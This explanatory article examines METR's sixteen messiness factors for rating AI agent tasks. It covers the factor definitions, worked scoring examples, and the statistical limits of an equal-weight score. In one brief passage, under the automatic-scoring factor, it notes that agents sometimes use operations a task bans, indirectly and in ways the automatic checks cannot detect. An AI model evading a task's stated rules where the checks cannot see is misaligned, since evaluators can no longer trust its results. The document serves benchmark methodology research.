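# Messiness ratings for AI agent tasks and how well they predict success

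## What makes a task messy, and why anyone rates it

A messy task for an AI agent is one with features that are common in real work but rare in benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems). The goal may be loosely specified, feedback on progress may be poor, the surroundings may change during the work, or a mistake may be impossible to undo. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, scored its own tasks for messiness in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A task's score is the number of messiness factors it has, from a list of sixteen yes-or-no properties.

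The messiness ratings were a side experiment in a paper mainly about how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. The messiness score can only be understood in relation to that measurement.

### Agents, tasks and timed people

In this literature, an AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model act on a computer. With METR's basic scaffold, the model writes a command in Python or Bash (a command-line language), and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. An agent task has three parts: written instructions, usually from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs long; starting material such as code, data or documentation; and a scoring function, code that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For tasks with continuous scores, Kwa and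 colleagues set a threshold that separates success from failure. They ran each agent about eight times on each task.

METR also paid people to do the tasks. These baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. The human task length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). One very slow attempt raises this figure less than it would raise an ordinary average. In a January 2026 note that METR published, one of the paper's main authors put the ordinary average about 25% higher.

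Kwa and colleagues leave failed attempts out when they calculate a task's length. Baseliners often failed for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as boredom or an interruption, and the pay scheme rewarded them for guessing quickly or giving up early. But often fewer than half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the researchers expect that leaving out the failures may have made their length estimates for those tasks too short.

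The researchers had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so they estimated one for each. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who had written tasks for METR reran the analysis without the estimated lengths and got almost the same trend in agent ability. This result is reassuring about the trend but less reassuring about any single long task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

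The messiness ratings cover two collections of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) spans software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full collection has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026). A family is a group of similar tasks on which an agent's results tend to be correlated. The 2025 paper used 97 of the tasks, from 46 families. These 97 tasks take humans from one minute to thirty hours. One of the shortest is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task of just under an hour, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster.

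RE-Bench has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. In one, the agent must restore the performance of a language model whose embeddings (its internal numerical codes for words) have been scrambled. In another, it must build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation. Baseliners did as well as they could in eight hours on each task, so every RE-Bench task has a human length of eight hours. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. The main measurement also used a third collection of 66 tasks, none longer than thirty seconds, but these got no messiness ratings.

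### What length leaves unexplained

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to this decline for each agent and used it to estimate the agent's 50% time horizon, the human task length at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model of April 2025, and about nine minutes for the older GPT-4o. The time horizon does not measure how long an agent works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current estimates, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. By May 2026 the strongest models had reached the limit of what the task suite could measure, and METR added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

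Human task length predicts success well. In a regression of average success across models on the logarithm of length, it accounts for about 80% of the variation. But the tasks in that regression run from one second to thirty hours, and almost any sensible measure of size would separate easy tasks from hard ones over a range that wide. Length is much less predictive among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon it put at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%.

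Two issues from METR's own code base show the same thing on a small scale. One required fixing a plotting step that crashed on a missing file path, and the other required adding simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer needed about five minutes for each, while outside baseliners, who did not know the code, needed 81 and 93 minutes. The maintainers graded solutions from 0 to 1, as they would review a colleague's work. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 over six attempts at fixing the crash and 0 over eight attempts at adding the comments.

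Models tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, so chance and the quirks of individual models could explain only some of this scatter. Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success on each task with the rate predicted from the task's length, then correlated the departures from that rate across pairs of models. The correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for the raw success rates. So something besides length makes a task hard for many agents. Part of the effect may come from the human times, since every model will look weak on a hard task that baseliners happened to finish quickly. The rest should come from properties of the tasks, and messiness is one candidate. It is not an obvious explanation, though, because *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis of four newer models, found little connection between such departures and simple task properties.

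### Five differences from real work

One reason to rate messiness was that the tasks lacked some features of real ones. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real tasks.

Code scores every task automatically, which restricts the form an answer can take and leaves less room for open-ended work or for judgement about what is worth doing. A later experiment, reported in METR's *Research Update* (2025), suggests what such scoring can miss. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects, and its code passed the human developers' tests in 38% of runs. Researchers read 15 of its submissions and found none fit to merge as submitted, because they lacked tests or documentation or the code fell short of the project's standards. Submissions that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of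 human repair on average. The sample is small and both projects have unusually strict standards, so the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge may be narrower elsewhere.

None of the tasks involves another autonomous agent. The closest are a few that involve writing code that can withstand an adversary. When people work with coworkers or against competitors, strategy and predicting what others will do become especially important, often in real time. Kwa and colleagues think such interaction probably makes tasks harder.

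Resource limits are lax. Real projects often turn on the careful use of something scarce, and few HCAST tasks do.

Single mistakes rarely ruin an attempt at the tasks, partly because tasks that punish one mistake would have made human baselines more expensive to collect. Kwa and colleagues contrast the tasks with chess, where one mistake can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning. The main exception in HCAST is submitting an answer too soon.

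The environments are also mostly static. Files and programs change only when the agent acts on them, whereas in much real work other people and processes keep changing the environment.

The ratings depend on several of these differences being matters of degree. A property that every task shares cannot explain why agents do better on one task than on another. Comparing tasks within HCAST and RE-Bench can therefore only provide evidence about features that vary among the tasks, even if the features that all of them lack matter more in practice.

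The sixteen messiness factors do not include context, the background knowledge that someone gains by working on a project for months, so a task can score low on messiness and still be very hard for a newcomer. METR designed its tasks to need little context. On issues from METR's own code base, outside baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, which suggests that context can save a lot of time. METR's January 2026 note lists low context, clear definition and lack of messiness as separate ways the benchmark differs from real work.

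### What the transcripts showed

The other part of the case came from transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and what the computer returned. Kwa and colleagues sampled 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by what had gone wrong. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so only twice. GPT-4 failed 8 times by giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, and o1 failed that way 16 times, possibly because it solved the easier tasks and its remaining failures were on harder ones.

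These counts describe the agent's error, not the kind of task, so they cannot show that messy tasks cause more failures. The claim about messiness is based on a broader, less formal review, in which contractors went through every run by every model in five groups of task families. These groups were chosen largely because newer models had improved on them. The contractors noted both progress and remaining weaknesses, two of which stood out.

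Agents did poorly without clear feedback. Given unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) or a script that checks answers, an agent can try something, look at the result and try again. Without these, all the models often had difficulty telling whether their solution was correct. The paper's examples are two tasks called "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", which were among the hardest for models relative to other tasks of about the same human length. In both, the agent must identify a hidden mathematical function, and each probe of the function uses up a scarce resource. The agent has to choose its probes carefully and then decide, on limited evidence, whether its guess is right. These tasks illustrate the problem well, but they combine weak feedback with a scarce resource and a need to gather information, so we can't tell from the failures which of the three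 caused them.

Agents also failed to look for information that was readily available. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file documenting an API, an interface through which programs exchange requests. Even agents that eventually succeeded typically guessed at the API's addresses first and opened the file only after an error. In a cybersecurity puzzle, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. The best models tried one encoding after another, and Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the right one.

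These findings cover models released up to early 2025, and at least one of the weaknesses looks smaller in later models. In *BBQ-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and Zhang gave ten language models and twelve first-year MIT students twenty problems that required finding a hidden function with a limited number of queries. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of them, and several other models also beat the students, though the Claude models tested did not. When models failed, a likely cause was that they had settled on a wrong hypothesis too early and kept choosing queries that seemed to confirm it. The scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because after each round the model saw the inputs on which it would have to make predictions, and Wu and colleagues found cases in which a model worked out the function from those inputs. The problems also differ from METR's, but it is no longer safe to generalise that agents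 cannot find hidden functions.

Impressions from transcripts could not settle how much messiness matters. The answer affects how to interpret Kwa and colleagues' finding that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, a trend they extrapolated to software tasks that take people a month. If agents do much worse on tasks that resemble real work, a horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what they can do at work. If they also improve more slowly on those tasks, the extrapolation fails too. A critic wrote in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and that this arguably should have been the headline result because those tasks are more realistic.

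Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and agents do worse on long tasks anyway, so a low success rate on the messier half does not by itself show that messiness is the cause. Researchers therefore had to use the ratings to test whether agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy tasks that take people just as long.

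## The sixteen factors and what each one asks

Kwa and colleagues chose messiness factors that they expected both to represent ways real tasks might be systematically harder than METR's own tasks and to be relevant to how well AI agents perform. They based these choices on expectations rather than measurements, and choosing properties because they should cause agents trouble biases the list towards finding that agents do badly on messy tasks.

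The criteria exclude some features of real work. Tedium is common and makes people give up, but it isn't an obvious problem for a machine, so it would probably fail on relevance. Features that make work easier, such as a colleague who can answer questions or a manager who will extend a deadline, can't qualify because a property has to make real tasks harder to count as representative. No feature of a task can therefore lower its messiness score.

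Several factors correspond to the five differences from real work, and others to the weaknesses that stood out in the transcripts. The paper lists all sixteen without grouping them, but they are easier to follow by subject: where the task comes from, the consequences of a mistake, what else is active in the environment, how the task defines its goal and scoring, and what it requires of the agent.

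### Where the task comes from

Only one factor, *real life source*, concerns where a task came from. A task qualifies if it represents a real piece of work from start to finish or comes from a problem someone actually had. It does not qualify if someone deliberately simplified it into a smaller, easier subtask. A rater who is unsure whether a task represents real work answers yes if that seems more likely than not.

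One HCAST task is to fix a subtle bug in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The task qualifies if the bug comes from the library's real history and the agent has to find it in the full code. If the task's author had instead copied the faulty function into a short file and told the agent to repair it, the simplification would rule the task out, even though the bug is real. HCAST's crossword tasks, in which the agent creates small puzzles such as a three-by-three grid, look more like exercises, so a rater could reasonably answer no.

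Unlike the other fifteen factors, a task's origin does not itself make any step harder. A real origin is only a proxy for the awkward details that real problems tend to have and that the other factors may miss. It could even help the agent, since a model may have seen a public bug and its fix during training.

### What a mistake costs

A task is *resource limited* if the agent has to use up a resource that it can't easily replenish during the task, and if using that resource wisely matters more to success than managing the default limits on time, cost and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Kwa and colleagues give two examples: a limited number of queries to a program that checks answers, and a permanent count of guesses that lowers the agent's score. The "blackbox" task, where the agent has reason to probe a hidden function sparingly, seems to fit.

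A RE-Bench task on scaling laws is a less clear case. The agent has to predict the best settings for a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, but it may experiment only with training runs of less than 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a fiftieth of that number. If the cap applies to each run separately, it restricts what the agent can do but isn't a resource that runs out.

A task is *not easily resettable* if the agent would struggle to return everything that matters for success to its starting state. Raters ignore the effects of obviously terrible actions, such as deleting the whole working environment. A reset counts as easy only if it needs no prior planning, so raters disregard any backup the agent could have made before it began. The agent may retrace its steps using the record of its actions. For example, it could easily undo a few edits to a text file, but not an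 email to a customer.

The third factor in this group, *irreversible mistake availability*, has the most exact threshold on the list. Raters imagine a person at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the task's field, with no prior knowledge of the particular task. The factor is present if, during the first half of their time on the task, this person has more than a 20% chance of making a mistake that permanently lowers the score they can achieve.

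Suppose a task allows ten queries and finding the answer takes eight. The factor is present if one in four weak professionals would waste three queries before understanding the problem, but absent if only one in ten would, even though the same mistake is possible. The rater has to guess this probability because METR's recordings show how skilled professionals work and reveal much less about how weak ones do.

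The test is also based on an imagined person, so it is an indirect guide to agents, which may ruin a task in ways that few people would. It counts only mistakes made in the first half of the work. Submitting too soon is the main way to ruin an HCAST attempt with one mistake, but a submission always comes at the end of a person's work, so under a literal reading of the test it can never count.

A task can be hard to reset even when a mistake is unlikely to rule out the best possible score. For example, an agent that upgrades a live database may be unable to restore the old version but still able to repair anything it breaks.

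### A changing environment and other actors

An agent works in a *dynamic environment* when its surroundings would change even if it did nothing, and dealing with those changes matters for success. The changes must affect a significant part of the task. Tuning a web server while its traffic rises and falls is an example.

Slow change presumably doesn't make an environment dynamic. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that some METR tasks rely on websites, which may have changed since METR timed people on those tasks. The recorded human time can then be a poor guide to how hard the task is now, but a page that stays the same during the attempt is still a static environment for the agent.

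A task has *difficult counterfactuals* if the agent would have trouble telling whether an effect came from its own actions (or its failure to act) or from something else. This has to be true of a significant part of the task that matters for success. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, an agent is improving the performance of a distributed computing system, which runs across many machines. The system sometimes goes through a cascade of slowdowns and failures, which the instructions don't mention. If a cascade follows a change the agent made, the change may have caused it, but so may chance or a shift in load.

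The other example could occur in an entirely static environment. Programmers often find bugs by adding logging, which is extra code that records what a program is doing. In some systems the logging itself alters the program's behaviour, so the agent cannot observe the original problem without disturbing it.

*Suboptimal behaviour exploited* applies to tasks in which the agent competes against other agents or programs that actively exploit its weaknesses. A task can also qualify if an adversary exploits weaknesses in the agent's output, even if the agent never meets an opponent while working. This matters for the five METR tasks in which the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary.

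A task can involve an attack and still lack this factor. The public part of HCAST, which *Think Fast* used, includes a security challenge in which the agent inserts database commands into a website's input. Another task is to find small changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them. The agent is the attacker in both, and the factor is absent unless the website or classifier responds by exploiting the agent's errors.

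*Real-time coordination* applies when the agent must coordinate with other agents or services as events unfold, or manage several of its own processes at the same time. Managing several training runs in parallel counts if the task requires or expects it, but watching a single run does not. METR's tasks contain no other autonomous agents, so a yes has to come from services or parallel processes. It therefore provides little evidence about coordination with people, which takes up much of an office worker's day.

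The definition of a dynamic environment has no such exception for a single training run. A run keeps changing while the agent waits, and the agent may need to stop it early if it goes wrong. Raters could disagree about whether that is a changing environment or a program doing what the agent told it to do.

### Goals and scoring

The first factor in this group, *not purely automatic scoring*, covers whether anything other than code helps determine the score. The paper's detailed conditions for it seem to be the wrong way round. They require that the scoring function never returns an empty result, that the task provides manual scoring instructions "in those cases", and that the code checks every rule in the task. The first and third conditions describe a task with fully automatic scoring, the opposite of what the factor is meant to identify. The second requires instructions for cases that the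 first rules out.

The sensible reading reverses those two conditions, so that a task counts if a person sometimes has to score it instead of the code, or if the instructions contain a rule that the code doesn't enforce, such as the paper's example of a ban on reverse engineering something. On this reading, the factor can be present even in a suite where code produces every score. The RE-Bench task that prohibits division and exponentiation is probably an example, because agents sometimes use those operations indirectly, in ways that automatic checks cannot detect.

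A task has the factor *implicit generalizability required* if there is a noticeable way to meet the stated conditions for success while producing something useless for the task's implied purpose, and if the scoring checks for this, either by code or by a person's review. Kwa and colleagues use the example of training a good small language model. An agent might reach the required accuracy with a model that takes a minute to produce each token, which nobody would want to use. A toy problem with no implied purpose cannot have this factor.

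Because this factor requires that someone check the unwritten standards, the answer depends partly on how the work is scored and can change even when the agent has to do the same things. In METR's experiment with real software issues, each project's unwritten standards were part of the task in any ordinary sense. The factor is absent if tests alone determine the score, because nothing checks those standards, but present if a maintainer reviews the same code.

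A *non-explicit scoring description* also has two parts. The task must leave out some of the constraints on which it scores the agent, or describe the scoring in a way that hides significant information, and this must leave the agent uncertain about what to do. For example, an agent might have to make a program both faster and smaller without knowing how much each counts, so it can't tell how far to sacrifice one for the other. A question about how many days there were in March 2022 doesn't qualify, even if it comes with no account of the scoring, because the missing information gives the agent no reason to behave differently.

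The last factor here is *no provided verification mechanisms*. It is present when the task gives the agent no way to check its answer or score during the attempt, and checking would take the agent a non-trivial amount of work. It applies to explaining why sales fell last year, because the agent can compare its explanation with more data but no single test will confirm it. It doesn't apply to speeding up a program, which the agent can time. A task can have this factor even if the agent could eventually check its answer.

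People often call work messy when it is underspecified, and Kwa and colleagues begin their description of messy work with tasks that are "under-specified or poorly scoped". The goal and scoring factors each cover one possible consequence of underspecification, and no single factor covers all of it. For example, a company's vague request that an agent make its website faster could earn four points. The task has implicit generalizability if a reviewer will reject a fast site with broken images, even though the request didn't mention images. The scoring description is non-explicit if speed and image quality both count, in unknown proportions. The reviewer's judgement means that the scoring is not purely automatic, and verification may also be missing if the agent has no access to the reviewer or any realistic test before it submits.

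Vagueness can also add nothing to a task's messiness rating. METR made a messier version of an HCAST task in which the agent searches nested folders for the answer to a question about a named report. It replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the question. The agent has fewer clues, but the correct answer is the same and the goal is just as definite, so none of the goal and scoring factors would change. The original task already involved searching for information. At most, a rater might decide that the meaningless names count as a novel situation.

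David Rein, the METR researcher who managed the development of HCAST's tasks, describes a more basic gap in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). He says much of the difficulty of real work is finding out what to do, whereas METR's tasks tell the agent what to do. A colleague of his would call hardly any of those tasks messy, partly for this reason and partly because code scores them. The colleague treats automatic scoring as close to decisive, but on METR's list it lowers a task's rating by one point out of sixteen. No factor on the list directly covers having to choose the goal.

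### What the task demands of the agent

*Self-modification required* covers tasks in which the agent must change part of itself, change the code through which it acts on its environment, create a new tool for itself, or create data that could help with any of these. Rewriting its own scaffold would count. On a generous reading, writing a small program to search a file that is too large to read would also count, since that program is a new tool. But the factor doesn't cover every task in which an agent happens to write a helper script, because the modification has to be required.

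*Self-improvement required* is much narrower. The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks. Producing training data that improves its general ability to act as an agent would qualify, but data that helps with one narrow task would count only as self-modification.

Work on other models does not count under either definition. In one RE-Bench task, the agent fine-tunes GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to be a good chatbot. In another, it builds scaffolding that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems. These tasks use many of the skills an agent would need to improve itself, but they don't change the agent.

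*Information seeking required* means that the agent has to gather information that nobody would expect it to have beforehand, for instance by probing an unfamiliar system. The HCAST task of working out data-conversion rules from example files qualifies, because the rules exist only in those files. The task of looking up simple facts on Wikipedia is harder to label, because a person would usually have to search but a large model may be able to answer without searching. The right label depends on which agent the rater has in mind and may change as newer models recall more facts.

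The definition also covers both information that is easy to find and information that the agent has to work for. A task can earn the point for requiring the agent to read a file named in the instructions or to design an experiment on a hidden function. The weakness in the transcripts was more specific. Agents did not look for useful information until a guess had failed.

A task involves a *novel situation* if it has an unusual constraint or property that is a significant source of its difficulty, so that the task would be significantly easier or more routine without it. In one RE-Bench task, for example, the agent has to build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation. Building such a model is familiar work for a machine-learning engineer, but the standard designs rely on both operations. In an AXRP interview, Rein describes a METR task that uses an altered version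 of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any data into a short fingerprint. The agent has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. It could largely follow a published attack if the task used ordinary MD5, but the altered version requires it to choose a suitable attack and understand it well enough to adapt it.

This definition includes difficulty, so a rater can mark a task as novel only if they judge that the novelty makes it hard. A dynamic environment, by comparison, only has to matter for success.

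### How one feature can earn several points

Many of the definitions combine conditions with "and" or "or", which affects what a yes or no means. When "and" joins two conditions, a task that clearly meets one gets the same zero as a task that meets neither. For example, a coding task with important unwritten standards that nobody checks scores zero on implicit generalizability, as a toy puzzle does. Definitions that use "or" can give the same point to tasks with little in common. One task may earn the point for real-time coordination because it involves running four training jobs, and another because it involves responding to a live service.

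Some factors also come close to implying others. An agent that cannot replenish its queries cannot restore the starting state, so nearly every resource-limited task is also hard to reset. Tasks where an irreversible mistake is likely are nearly always hard to reset too, because otherwise the agent could return to the start and try again. An agent can hardly improve itself permanently without modifying itself or making data for that purpose, so a self-improvement task almost always involves self-modification. A requirement that is checked but not stated leaves a gap in the scoring description, and the task gets a second point if that gap leaves the agent unsure how to act.

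The table lists some task features and the factors that each feature could satisfy by itself. Whether a feature satisfies all of its listed factors depends on the details of the task.

| Feature of the task | Factors it could satisfy |
|---|---|
| A small, fixed number of queries | Resource limited; not easily resettable; irreversible mistake availability; novel situation |
| An unstated requirement that a reviewer enforces | Implicit generalizability required; non-explicit scoring description; not purely automatic scoring |
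| A live system whose load changes unpredictably | Dynamic environment; difficult counterfactuals; not easily resettable |
| An opponent that reacts during the attempt | Suboptimal behaviour exploited; dynamic environment; difficult counterfactuals |
| Having to create data that makes the agent better in general | Self-improvement required; self-modification required |

The "blackbox" task could earn up to six points from two features. The hidden function could earn one for information seeking and one for missing verification. The costly probes could earn up to four more because the agent has a limited resource, it cannot recover what it spends, a less capable person might waste too much early on, and the cost may be the unusual constraint that makes the problem hard. If METR allowed unlimited free probes, the task could lose those four points, although the agent would still have to identify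 the same function.

How much each kind of messiness can add to a task's total depends on how many factors the list gives it. The rubric in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* combines limited queries, states that are hard to recover from and irreversible mistakes in one factor, but has five factors for how well an agent can check its own score. METR has three factors for the consequences of mistakes and one for checking. There may be good reasons for either choice. Still, two tasks with four points each may be very different, because one may have four separate complications while the other gets all its points from a limit on guesses.

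## From yes-or-no labels to a score

Kwa and colleagues scored 97 HCAST tasks and the seven RE-Bench tasks in two steps. Raters (two contractors and a researcher) marked each of the sixteen factors as present or absent in each task. The researchers then counted every present factor as 1 and every absent factor as 0, and added them up:

*M* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>16</sub>

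Here *M* is the messiness score and each *x* is the label for one factor. Every factor has the same weight. The sum does not include the task's length or the agents' results.

### Two worked examples

METR's preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o includes two kinds of task that are useful to compare because people took about the same time on each. The data-conversion tasks ("munge_data") averaged 30 minutes and the hidden-function tasks ("blackbox") averaged 31. These times are rough, since METR had at most two human attempts per task, and the 2025 paper lists a conversion task at 56 minutes. The labels below are illustrations based on the published definitions and short task descriptions, not METR's own ratings.

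In the conversion task, the agent writes a script based on example files, so information seeking clearly applies. Three other factors are debatable:

- *Real life source.* Programmers often convert data between formats, but they usually have documentation or a colleague to ask. A rater could see the task as real work or as a simplified exercise.
- *No provided verification mechanisms.* If the examples come in matching pairs, the agent can run its script on one file and compare the result with the other. That is an easy check, although the agent has to set it up, and a script that passes may still fail on new data.
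- *Implicit generalizability required.* A script that merely memorised the examples would be useless. The factor applies if the instructions ask only for a match with the examples while the scoring uses other files.

The other twelve factors seem absent. The agent can delete a bad script and start again, nothing changes while it works, and the script is the required output, not a new tool for the agent. The score is therefore between 1 and 4, and 1 or 2 seems the most natural reading.

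In the hidden-function task, the function comes from a known set of candidates. A correct answer earns full marks only if the agent used the optimal number of queries, and each extra query lowers the score. The agent can check an answer before submitting it, but checking also uses queries.

The four factors that clearly apply are information seeking and the three about the consequences of mistakes. Each query used permanently lowers the score, and a weak professional would very probably waste at least one early on.

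It is less clear whether the situation is novel, because a rater might not find a penalty for queries unusual in this kind of puzzle. The missing-verification factor is also doubtful. The task provides a way to check an answer, so a literal reading gives no point, but a rater could argue that a check that lowers the score shouldn't count. The total is between 4 and 6.

| Factor | Data conversion | Hidden function |
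|---|---|---|
| Information seeking required | Yes | Yes |
| Resource limited | No | Yes |
| Not easily resettable | No | Yes |
| Irreversible mistake availability | No | Yes |
| Novel situation | No | Debatable |
| No provided verification mechanisms | Debatable | Debatable |
| Real life source | Debatable | No |
| Implicit generalizability required | Debatable | No |
| The other eight factors | No | No |
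| **Messiness score** | **1 to 4** | **4 to 6** |

Someone with the full instructions and the scoring code could settle some of the debatable labels. On most readings of the labels, the hidden-function task is several points messier than a conversion task that takes people just as long.

### Low scores, especially for short tasks

The average score across the 104 tasks is 3.2 out of 16, so a typical task has about a fifth of the factors. No task scores above 8.

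Kwa and colleagues estimate that a task such as "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. Even a 9 would be higher than the score of any task they tested, so applying their results to such work means extrapolating. The estimate is also very loose, since its six-point span is almost as wide as the 0-to-8 range that contains every task in the two suites.

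Messier tasks tended to take humans longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. Success rates tended to be high for short, tidy tasks and low for long, messy ones.

The link with length has at least two plausible explanations. First, a short task has little room for complications. Someone looking up a fact in one minute has no time to manage several training runs or watch a system change. Second, complications slow people down, so adding one makes a task longer. If that happens often, comparing tasks of equal length leaves out part of the effect of messiness. The comparison captures only the difficulty a factor causes agents beyond the difficulty it causes people.

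The link between messiness and length also leaves few short, messy tasks in the data. To separate the effects of the two, a researcher would ideally have many tidy and many messy tasks at both short and long lengths. As it is, evidence about how messiness affects short tasks has to come from a handful of cases.

### What an equal-weight sum assumes

As a plain count of factors, the score assumes nothing about agents. The assumptions come in when a researcher uses it to predict how well agents will do. The simplest prediction is a straight line:

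departure from expected success = *a* − *b* × *M*

The expected success rate is predicted from the task's length, and *b* is how much each additional point of messiness lowers the success rate. The same *b* applies to every factor, so a live environment that keeps changing is assumed to lower the success rate as much as a vague scoring description or a real-world origin. There is no particular reason to expect these effects to be equal. A real-world origin may have no effect, whereas a limit on queries can determine whether the agent succeeds at all.

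A complication may even help an agent. Kwa and colleagues compared the two versions of their folder-search task. People needed 53 minutes for the messier version instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The question in the original version mentioned the "AR report". The agent often searched the files for exactly that term, found nothing because the file used "ARA report", and guessed. The messier version left out the name, so the agent searched more broadly and found the answer more often.

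The experiment covers one task, with only about a hundred runs by o1. If the runs were split evenly between the versions, chance alone could fairly easily produce a 16-percentage-point gap. The changes also barely affect the task's messiness score, so the experiment does not measure how much any factor reduces success. But it shows that a change can be bad for people and harmless or useful for an agent, which a sum of sixteen positive terms cannot represent.

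The line also assumes that factors do not interact, so each one lowers the prediction by *b* whatever else is in the task. But limited queries and the lack of a way to check an answer, for example, may interact. An agent with unlimited queries can test its guess on fresh inputs, even without an official checker. An agent with few queries but a checker it can use freely can submit candidates until one passes. An agent with neither has lost both ways of recovering from a bad guess, so the two factors together may reduce success by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Overlapping factors, such as limited queries and difficulty in resetting, may instead reduce it by less than the sum.

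A different problem is that rare factors have little influence on the fitted value of *b*, because each adds a point to only a few tasks. That value mostly reflects the common factors, but the line applies it to the rare ones too. For example, only five of METR's tasks involve an adversary. If the adversary is three times as damaging as the average factor, the fitted line will barely reflect the difference.

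Two tasks can therefore have the same score and pose different problems. Two hypothetical tasks, A and B, would both score 3. In task A, an agent keeps a simulated website running while traffic changes. It has to coordinate several services, and it often can't tell whether an improvement came from its own adjustment or from a lull in traffic. The instructions explain how the system works, and a display shows how well the agent is doing throughout. In task B, an agent reads a real company's old emails to find the date on which a manager first learned of a fault. The problem comes from real life, the agent has to look for the information, and it has no way to check the date before submitting.

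Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's three factors lower an agent's success rate by 12, 10 and 8 percentage points, and B's by 0, 4 and 8. The totals are 30 points for A and 12 for B. A line fitted to equal numbers of tasks like A and B would subtract 7 points per factor, or 21 for each task. Its predicted success rates would be right on average but 9 points too high for A and 9 points too low for B. The messiness score also doesn't show what would help. A tool that lets agents check their answers could improve results on B and do nothing for A, which already displays its score.

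### Other ways to combine the labels

An alternative is to give each factor its own coefficient, replacing *b* × *M* with *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>16</sub>*x*<sub>16</sub>. Fitting these coefficients to the data would then estimate how much each factor matters. Allowing every pair of factors to interact would add another 120 coefficients.

METR's suites are too small for this, partly because ten crossword tasks from one family provide much less information than ten unrelated tasks. In its main analysis, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the size of its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three separate tasks. If each RE-Bench task counts as its own family, the 104 tasks fall into 53 families, or about three per coefficient. Running an agent more times on each task doesn't help much, because it measures the same tasks better but adds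 no new combinations of factors.

A rough calculation suggests the estimates would be imprecise. Suppose there is one data point per family, and results still vary by about 30 percentage points (one standard deviation) after allowing for length. For a factor present in 5 of 53 families, the standard error of the estimated effect is 30 × √(1/5 + 1/48), or about 14 points. The 95% margin is then about 28 points either way, too wide to tell a serious obstacle from a harmless factor. Even for a factor present in half the families, the margin is about 16 points. The margin for the single coefficient *b* is only about 4 points if messiness scores have a standard deviation of 2.

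Overlap between factors makes the separate estimates less precise. If the other fifteen factors account for 80% of the variation in one factor, the margin of error for that factor more than doubles. If two factors always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects, and if a factor never occurs, the data contain no information about it. Researchers can avoid these problems by adding the factors into one score and testing only whether tasks with more of them go worse, though this doesn't show which factors are responsible.

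*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested about 25 factors of its own one at a time. At the usual 5% threshold, 25 tests would produce about one false positive, so the author widened the confidence intervals. Only one factor then passed, and only barely, on one of three measures. That factor was whether an agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows. Some factors deliberately combined several conditions. One required that the agent could easily check a good proxy for its score, improve that score in small steps, and probably avoid having to discard a half-working solution. These combined factors did not produce a clear signal either.

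With more tasks, a researcher could fit weights inside METR's existing curve, which gives an agent's chance of success as σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)). Here *t* is the human task length, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Subtracting a weight *w* inside the inner parentheses for each factor present would have the same effect as multiplying the task's length by *e*<sup>*w*</sup>. A weight of 0.69, for example, would mean that a factor makes a task as hard for the agent as one twice as long. Such weights would be easier to interpret than points on a scale of sixteen.

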